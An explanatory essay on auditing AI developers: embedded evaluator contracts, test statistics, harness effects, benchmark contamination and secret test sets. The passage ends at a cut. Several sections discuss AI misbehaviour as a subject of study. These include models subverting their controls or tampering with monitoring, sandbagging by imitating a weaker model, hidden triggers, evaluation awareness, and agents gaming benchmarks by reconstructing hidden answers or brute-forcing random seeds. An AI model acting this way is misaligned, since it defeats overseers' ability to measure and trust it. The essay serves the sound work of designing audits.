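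There is also good evidence that documents matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about those risks. METR's objections included the sample size and framing of a survey about how people used the model. An auditor who only queried the model would not have found the survey's weaknesses.

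The benefit of seeing training data is less certain. Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI gives it access to relevant training data, but Apollo has not yet reported what it learned from them.

Auditors can get much of this access remotely. For a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) remotely received the model's unedited reasoning and a version labelled "railfree". Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss how to protect both the evaluator and the developer during remote tests that go deeper than black-box queries. Enclaves can also run tools that record internal states. The main advantage of being on site is that an evaluator who finds an unexpected record can ask the person who made it about it, and then look for more.

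### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 29 September executives of six companies signed a White House document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it pledges work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", a weaker promise because it doesn't require employee-level access.

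Reuters also reported, citing unnamed sources, that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The terms vary widely between evaluators, as the main arrangements from July to November show.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
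|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI: one researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and OpenAI's devices | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic: six people, announced 15 October | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
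| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI: six people for four months, announced 16 November | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks, announced 16 November | Selected models, tests of their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and the results | No public results about models used only inside the company |

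OpenAI received a 61-page report from its early pilot that the public didn't see, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic has since gone further, announcing employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions.

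OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) notes that Apollo must send follow-up requests about confidential information through the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this freedom to explain its own limits as essential to the arrangement.

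Two other evaluators have agreements with OpenAI. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

According to thezvi, these pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission, since checking company procedures is the work that most clearly requires an auditor inside the company. Transluce and OpenAI intend to study in early 2027 how test results affect release decisions, which would fill part of the gap.

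### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the best-known objection to relying on access in its title, and examines how to make the results of the promised access useful. An evaluator could read thousands of internal documents and still give outsiders little reason to believe the conclusion. They need to state a claim that could turn out to be false, explain how they tested it, and keep records that others can check.

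Supporters of embedding can accept all of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer and report the results publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests four such claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

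1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

These claims need different evidence. A sample of records can't prove the third claim, though one confirmed attempt would disprove it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Evaluators therefore need either complete records or a claim that allows for a small rate of failure. SC Media also recommends recording the version that ran, its configuration, who approved it and what changed, so that an evaluator who later finds a fault can identify the affected tests.

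Expertise and repeatable tests matter too, as Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Auditors inside the company still face the difficulty of applying test results elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test.

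Confidentiality is another problem. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can examine sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible. Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar purpose, but anyone can check them, so readers don't have to trust an evaluator.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much trust this can require. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret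 it.

METR had reported that, with a few stated exceptions, none of the information redacted in the February and March pilot was important to its conclusions. The two assessments covered different subjects, so comparing them doesn't prove that deeper access leads to more redaction. But a company's most informative records may often be the ones it least wants competitors to see.

### Can an insider stay independent?

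Evaluators who work inside a company may become reluctant to criticise it, because the company chose them and they depend on its staff for explanations and on its managers for continued access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is useful but limited, because a bank can't choose its regulator or end the supervision when it becomes inconvenient.

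Commercial ties add to the concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

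Staff must also feel able to speak to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the remaining staff may now be more cautious, and an evaluator who can speak only to employees the company selects would find it hard to tell whether they are.

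Measures to protect trade secrets can weaken independence further. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a ban would limit evaluators' ability to apply what they learn at one company to the next, which is one of the main benefits of using outsiders.

Working outside a company doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol remotely, but under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February report after working closely with the company on several reviews. The right to publish seems to matter more than where the evaluator works, although one critical review doesn't show that evaluators will remain as frank after years inside a company.

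### Unannounced tests during training

An embedded evaluator could also run unannounced timed challenges on successive versions of a model during training, though this is a proposal rather than current practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has suggested a related approach of testing at intervals throughout a model's life, such as when it surpasses earlier models during training or is given new tools after release.

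The developer would publish a commitment to each saved version of the model, so it couldn't substitute another later. The evaluator would then choose versions at random and test them through the developer's ordinary internal tools, under a fixed time limit and grading rule.

Suppose a developer saves 20 versions, and four from the middle of training tamper with their monitoring in 5% of tasks. The behaviour disappears by the end of training, so testing only the final version would miss it. If the evaluator picks ten versions at random and gives each 60 challenges, the chance of seeing at least one case of tampering is about 94%. Testing only five versions lowers that chance to about 70%.

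These figures assume that the models don't recognise the challenges as tests. An evaluator who knows how staff use the models could make the challenges resemble real internal work and read the models' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test. Testing ten versions would take 600 challenges, so a program would have to generate most of them. The developer would need to keep the challenges and answers out of later training, and the evaluator could check this in the training records.

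Surprise tests would be difficult under an agreement like Apollo's with OpenAI, which limits the work to agreed models, periods and questions. The parties could still agree beforehand on the pool of model versions and the general type of task, and let the evaluator choose the dates and challenges in secret.

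## What a pass and a failure each show

An auditor can usually conclude more from a success than from a failure. If a system solves new problems under conditions that rule out leaked answers and human help, it must be able to solve them under those conditions. A system that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor prompts or tools, refused the task, or underperformed on purpose.

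A pass can also have explanations other than the claimed capability, but most of them come from how the auditor runs the test, so the auditor can address them. For example, a system that only guesses has about a 6% chance of passing a test with 20 yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 14. With four options per question, the chance falls to about three in 100,000, and a correct five-page proof is practically impossible to guess. The other explanations for a failure lie mostly in the model and how the developer prepared it, which an outside auditor controls much less.

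*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may fail a single item because its output happened to be unstable, the wording was ambiguous, or the software misread the answer. The paper calls such a failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and looks instead for consistent failure across similar tasks. This filters out accidental failures, but a missing tool or a bad setting also causes consistent ones.

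Refusals are easier to recognise than other causes of failure, and an auditor should count them separately. Suppose a system refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 45 of the other 60. A customer would get a 45% success rate. Someone who got around the refusals might get about 75%, if the refused tasks are no harder than the rest. A government worried about misuse should look at that higher figure.

### How much a small test can show

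Luck strongly affects the result of a short test, even a fair one. The table gives the chance of passing each of three tests for systems with different true success rates.

| True success rate | At least 14 of 20 | At least 16 of 20 | At least 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 63% | 99.4% |
| 70% | 61% | 24% | 55% |
| 60% | 25% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

A score of 14 out of 20 is good evidence that a system's true success rate is above 50%, but much weaker evidence that it is above 60%. If the auditor thought beforehand that the true rate was equally likely to be 80% or 60%, a pass would raise the probability that it was 80% to only about 79%. A pass mark of 16 fails most systems with a 60% rate, but it also fails a system with an 80% rate more than a third of the time. The auditor needs more challenges to reduce both errors.

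An auditor can also report the range of success rates that fit a score. ProofCouncil passed six of First Proof's ten problems in June. Even if those problems had been a random sample of research mathematics, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 26% to 88%.

The method of calculating the range matters when the test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, compared several methods on simulated tests with known success rates. The usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives ranges that are too narrow. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The exact method gives ranges that are too wide, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. For six successes on ten problems, the Wilson interval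 is about 31% to 83%, which is somewhat narrower than the exact range but still too wide to distinguish a mediocre system from a very good one.

The usual formula fails when a system solves nothing, because it gives a range of zero width, as if the auditor knew that the true rate was exactly 0%. The calculation for claims of exactly 0% works better here. After 60 independent failures in a row, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. This limit applies only to the prompts, tools and computing budget that the auditor used.

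### What the calculations assume

The challenges have to be a fair sample of the tasks the claim covers. Suppose half of those tasks are easy and half are hard, and a system solves 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. If the auditor picks 15 easy tasks and five hard ones, the expected score is 82.5%, which overstates the system's overall success rate even though it really solved the tasks it was credited with.

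The trials also have to be independent. If 60 challenges are ten variations on each of six problems, and a system that can't solve one variation of a problem can't solve the rest, the auditor has six pieces of evidence instead of 60. If the system failed all of them, the auditor could conclude only that its success rate is below 39%, rather than below 5%. Generated tasks are especially prone to this, because a program can produce thousands of challenges that differ only in their names and numbers.

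Finally, the parties have to fix the pass mark before they see any results. If a system scores 12 out of 20 and the developer then persuades the auditor that 12 was a reasonable mark, the numbers in the table no longer apply. With a mark of 12, a system with a 50% success rate passes 25% of the time instead of 6%, and one with a 60% success rate passes 60% of the time instead of 25%.

Even in a sound test, someone has to decide what counts as being able to do a task. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed an answer. For example, one system might always solve the same half of the tasks, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score about 50% with one attempt per task. With five attempts, the first still solves 50%, but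 the second solves about 97%. A customer who can recognise a correct answer and try again would much prefer the second system, so a capability claim should state how many attempts it allows.

### One model, two scores

The harness can change a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so a system has to work out the rules by playing. Its scores take into account how many actions the system needs compared with people, so they are not simple success rates. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

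The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model selects. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long sessions. The higher score also cost less to produce, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. With OpenAI's context management, the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with the lowest when reasoning effort was set to "none". In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra did much better with no reasoning effort under OpenAI's context management than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Reporting the best of six runs also makes more difference to the standard result, since the six scores with OpenAI's context management are all nearly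 the same.

OpenAI had described a similar effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every move. OpenAI had an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra, on games outside the public set, support its explanation. The 13.3% score was accurate for the official harness, but it greatly underestimated what the model could do.

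A claim that Astra scores at least 90% would be true with OpenAI's context management and false with the standard harness, and neither score is the "real" one. The standard harness score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they are all tested the same way. The other score is more useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's context management. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without mentioning that this result depended on OpenAI's context management.

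Comparing two scores is misleading when they come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Tools also make results harder to interpret. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it wrote small programs to solve mazes and predict guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

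This also happens outside games. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation affected performance on certain multi-step tasks with tools much more than differences between model versions did. This matters most for "at most this able" claims, where the developer has no reason to bring its best harness. If OpenAI had claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol scores at most 15% on the public games, a test with the official harness would have supported the claim, but changing two settings would have disproved it.

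### Claims that a system cannot do something

The usual response to this difficulty is to treat the result as a minimum. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their capability results as lower bounds, together with the elicitation methods they used, and that independent groups need the resources to try what the developer can't. The paper also concedes that the same uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access to a model, since caution is reasonable when a developer can't say what other people will get it to do.

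A test can also be unfair to a developer whose "at most" claim is true. If a developer claims a success rate of at most 5% on network break-ins, the auditor might set 60 challenges and reject the claim after a single success. A system with a true rate of 1% would fail this audit about 45% of the time. If the auditor sets 181 challenges and allows up to four successes, a system with a true rate above 5% still has less than a 5% chance of passing, but the 1% system passes about 96% of the time. These calculations assume that the challenges bring out everything the system can do.

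Google DeepMind tried to support a much broader claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It then used tests to argue that the model fell short of these requirements.

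In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the safety case, with little contact with Google DeepMind. For each claim, they asked whether the model's failures would be more likely if it lacked the ability than if it had it. The failures moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably show top-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. Barrett and colleagues reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

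One reason was that the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, and the reviewers estimated that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. If the tests had been independent random draws, eleven failures would put the success rate below 24%, while three would only put it below 63%. The real tests weren't random draws, so these figures only illustrate how much the overlap weakens the evidence. A model might also understand its situation and still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly.

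The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests useful, one on covering up traces and one on getting prohibited content past a monitor. A third tested whether a model could influence people's decisions without their noticing, and current models succeeded 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers counted this result as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim, though they thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

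Barrett and colleagues also question whether a model would need stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers, though nobody had tried to hide anything. This objection is partly about wording, because Google DeepMind's reasoning concerned scheming but its headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. Still, a claim of this kind assumes both that the model lacks an ability and that harm requires that ability. Tests of the model can support only the first assumption.

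The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it only as research. It fell far short of that standard. They note that safety-critical industries may require a failure probability of about one in a billion. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. No existing AI evaluation comes close to this, so much of the support has to come from other evidence about how the developer built and supervises the system.

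More challenges would not solve the problem if the same fault affected all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something, such as a bad harness setting or deliberate underperformance, completely hides an ability. A system with the ability then has at least a 20% chance of failing every challenge, whether there are 60 or 60,000. If the auditor initially thought the system was equally likely to have or lack the ability, failures alone cannot bring the probability that it has the ability below about 17%. To go lower, the auditor has to make the hidden fault less likely, for instance by having a separate team try other prompts, tools and harnesses.

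### When a system may be hiding an ability

Sandbagging is the hardest of these faults to rule out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the testing team could not reliably tell models that underperformed on purpose from models that did not. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation of its own safety case, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the case contains no argument for ruling it out.

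Behavioural tests can establish a minimum for what a system can distinguish, but not a maximum. Similarly, people with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind, but people who can't tell red from green can't reliably name the colours on a well-designed test. Mahran (2026) proves a formal version of this for AI evaluation in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. If a system can't distinguish two inputs, it has to give both the same answer, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will see the mistake after trying both. But if a system makes finer distinctions than the evaluator, it can group the inputs as the evaluator does and answer as though it saw no further difference.

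An auditor can't detect an exact imitation of a weaker model from its behaviour, however long the questioning lasts. Mahran concludes that a safety case using behaviour alone to show that a model lacks an ability must assume the model cooperated. New questions and deadlines don't remove this assumption, because a model can imitate a weaker one on questions it hasn't seen before.

The theorem is about perfect concealment, though, which real models may not achieve. It assumes that the system can work out how a weaker model would answer and give those answers, but the theory doesn't account for how hard this is. A model that tries to imitate a weaker one might fail easy questions while solving harder ones, and an auditor could notice the inconsistency. The theory also treats a model as a different system after further training, so the theorem doesn't rule out that extra training on the task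 would reveal a hidden ability.

### Behaviour too rare to find

An auditor may also want to show that a system almost never does something harmful. The spot-check could expose false reports with 29 re-checks because 10% of the reports were false, but harmful behaviour may be thousands of times rarer. A model might behave well on nearly every input and badly only on a few inputs that researchers call triggers.

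If each query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a trigger, 500 queries have about a 4.9% chance of meeting at least one. The auditor needs about 30,000 queries to raise that chance to 95%.

Choosing each question in light of earlier answers doesn't always help an auditor find a model's hidden triggers. Srivastava (2026) shows this in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* by imagining a model whose triggers a random hash function has scattered across all possible inputs. On every other input, the model answers exactly as a safe model would. Earlier answers therefore contain no clue about where the triggers are, and each new question has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting one. Whatever strategy the auditor uses, the chance of finding a trigger is at most the number of queries multiplied by the trigger rate, which is 5% for 500 queries.

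This bound is mathematically simple and hard to dispute, but it describes the worst case. Triggers in real models often share a feature, such as a topic, language or phrase. A model that behaves badly when asked about one topic in a particular language may also give slightly odd answers when the language is right and the topic is close. An auditor who follows up on those answers can find the trigger much sooner. Srivastava states that his results don't imply that typical trained models work like his construction.

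The construction also limits how much harm an auditor can miss. Scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in ordinary use as they are in the test. If a model that passes the test misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 uses, it still behaves well nearly all the time, but a service with a million uses a day would have about 100 cases of bad behaviour a day. That may be tolerable if the behaviour is a rude reply and unacceptable if it is an attack on a computer network.

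For that, the triggers have to be rare in the test and common in use. Suppose one model is always safe, and another behaves harmfully in half of its real uses but meets its trigger in only 1 of 10,000 test queries. After 500 random test queries, the two models will almost certainly look the same. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating the rate of harm will be off by at least 12 percentage points on average for one of them.

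Whether this can happen depends on why the test differs from real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and sold to someone in a snowy region. This is realistic, but explaining it doesn't require a theory of hidden triggers. An auditor who knows where people will drive the car can test it in snow. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the auditor can't sample from real use.

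In another version, the people who run the system hold a secret key and use it to create inputs that trigger the behaviour. The auditor can't create such inputs without breaking the encryption, so even unlimited queries wouldn't realistically help. But someone has to plant this mechanism on purpose, and it works only if the auditor has no other access to the calculation that checks for the trigger. This version matters if the auditor suspects sabotage by the developer or by someone who tampered with the model, and much less for faults that arise by accident in training.

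Evaluation awareness is the most worrying case because the model's behavior changes when it detects that it is not being tested, which

 is rarely true during an audit and normally true afterwards, and because triggering the change requires no secret key or odd choice of test data.

Auditors may be able to estimate the risk of ordinary rare faults before one appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response. Auditors can then use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk from far more queries. This requires future queries to resemble those in the test, and the probabilities to follow a regular pattern up to the rarest cases. Many accidental faults may meet these conditions, but Srivastava's scattered triggers would not, because the ordinary queries around them have no raised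 probability of a harmful response.

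## Whether hidden challenges prevent memorisation and gaming

The calculations so far assume that a system earns its score by doing the tasks. It may instead have seen the answers in training, practised heavily on the same style of question, or found a shortcut through the test environment. The developer may also have published only its best result.

New questions largely prevent a system from using remembered answers. However, a developer can still train for the style of a test or choose which results to publish, and a system can still read an answer file that the auditor left within its reach.

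### Remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a system gets a real bug report from one of 12 public software projects and has to fix the code. Automatic tests that the system can't see then check whether the fix works. However, the bug reports and the programmers' own fixes are on the public web, so they can contaminate a system's training data.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark, which OpenAI had assembled in 2024. The company had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. Because it had access to the fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix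 or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's bug report and fix when given only the task's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI also found faults in the grading. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

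The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, so it covers about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible to solve fairly and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse, because a system that has memorised the original fix can also supply the function name that the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced a setting that the tests required but the task never explicitly asked for. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect memorisation more than programming ability.

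Tasks written after a model's training would have prevented the contamination, though not the flawed tests. Even then, the answer to a new question may already be published. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it was useful research, but the problem was meant to test something else. An auditor can reduce this risk by having a capable AI system search the literature for each answer before the test.

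### Who has seen the secret questions

Keeping questions off the web isn't enough if the developer can see them. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI's access to them became the subject of a dispute in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

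OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A commenter quoted in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a developer could still benefit in other ways, such as by trying several training methods and keeping the one that did best on the secret problems. The commenter did not claim that OpenAI had done this.

Epoch AI responded with a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly.

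The holdout problems later allowed a direct check. On the three easier tiers of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those it didn't. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the easier tiers had only 53 held-out problems, so a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance, and the comparison could have missed a real advantage of several points.

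### How a secret set wears out

A developer can learn the answers to a secret test from its scores alone, without knowing the questions. Suppose an auditor has 100 yes-or-no questions and reports the total score after every submission. A developer answers "yes" to everything and scores 52. It then changes its first answer to "no" and scores 53, so the correct answer to the first question is "no". By changing one answer at a time, it can work out the whole answer key in 100 submissions.

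A real system did something similar with more detailed feedback. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relays an example reported by the makers of another benchmark, EdgeBench. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools, received the size of its error on each case and used these errors to reconstruct the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions.

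Repeated use makes a secret test less reliable even when developers are honest. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of its system, each with a true success rate of 70%, and tests them all on the same 100 secret tasks. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 78% or 79% by luck, but it would still solve only about 70% of new tasks. If the developer keeps that version, improves it and repeats the process, each round of selection fits the system more closely to the peculiarities of those 100 tasks.

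Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) how to slow this down. The developer first measures its system on a practice set from the same source as the secret set. The auditor compares the two scores and reports a number according to a rule:

1. If the scores are close, the auditor repeats the practice score, which the developer already knows.
2. If they are far apart, the auditor reports the secret score with a little random noise added.

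With a threshold of about 5 points, the auditor reports 71% for a system that scores 71% on the practice tasks and 70% on the secret set. The developer learns only that its own estimate was roughly right. If the practice score is 85%, the auditor reports a number near 70%, and the developer learns that it has overfitted, or adapted its system too closely to the practice tasks. The auditor also randomises the threshold slightly so that its choice of reply doesn't reveal too much about the secret set.

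The secret set can then be reused many more times, though not indefinitely. The auditor counts how often it reveals a large difference, and replaces the set when the count reaches a limit. The guarantee also requires a large set, because noise strong enough to protect even 100 tasks would make the result nearly useless. The method therefore suits generated tasks better than problems written by experts.

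Enclaves and hashed answers can hide a test's questions or answers, but they still let the developer learn its score, which leaks information about the test. An auditor can slow this leak by reporting only a pass or a failure and limiting the number of attempts.

### Where new questions can come from

The most reliable remedy is to use each problem only once, as First Proof does, so that developers cannot have learned anything about it from earlier scores. But an auditor that runs ten audits a year with 100 tasks each would need 1,000 new tasks a year. If each task takes four hours to write and check, that is 4,000 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs.

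Generated variants cost far less, but a system may work out how the generator operates. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The environment calculated all its random numbers from a single seed. The agent tried about 200,000 possible seeds, found the one that matched what it had seen, and then picked the best option every time. Another generator was meant to test whether a system could infer causes from data, but it always listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

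Auditors can prevent the seed search by drawing the seed from a much larger range, such as random 128-bit numbers, which have more than 10^38 possible values. They also need to be careful with the public lottery seeds that Couteau and colleagues suggest. If the generator produces the answers along with the tasks, a system with web access and a copy of the generator could look up the lottery numbers and calculate the answers. In that case, auditors should cut off web access or keep the part of the generator that produces the answers private. An ordering pattern is harder to prevent because auditors first have to notice it.

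Questions about future events have no answers to leak. A system could forecast next month's inflation figure, for example, but the auditor would have to wait for the figure to come out before grading the forecast. Luck also matters a great deal, since a good forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should expect three in ten not to happen. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time takes roughly 500 independent questions, and dozens of questions can depend on the same election or market crash. The system may also copy public forecasts. The main limitation is that this tests forecasting, so it is weak evidence of whether a system can write software.

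Unsolved mathematical problems offer similar protection without a fixed date. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that every solution to the problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set had appeared after the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had evaluated. The protection is temporary because people or AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems, and future models may train on those solutions.

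Models can also write questions for each other. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models competed for 50 rounds. In each round, every model tried to write a short program and asked all six models, itself included, what the program would output. Running the program gave the correct answer, so the scoring needed no human or AI judge. The instructions rewarded correct answers, to encourage each model to write questions that it could answer and its rivals couldn't. Software rejected questions that were too similar to the same model's earlier ones.

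Questions from four weaker models were enough to rank two stronger ones, and the ranking hardly changed when the stronger models added their own questions. This is encouraging for auditors, who may not have a question-writer as capable as the system they are testing.

However, when Gould and colleagues kept only questions that the model writing them could answer reliably, most models did best on their own questions. An auditor would therefore have to leave out questions written by the audited developer's models. The models might also share a weakness that none of their questions tests. Any system that can run code can solve these particular puzzles trivially. The method also produces only a ranking, which can't confirm that a system solves 80% of a class of tasks.

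### Training for the style of a test

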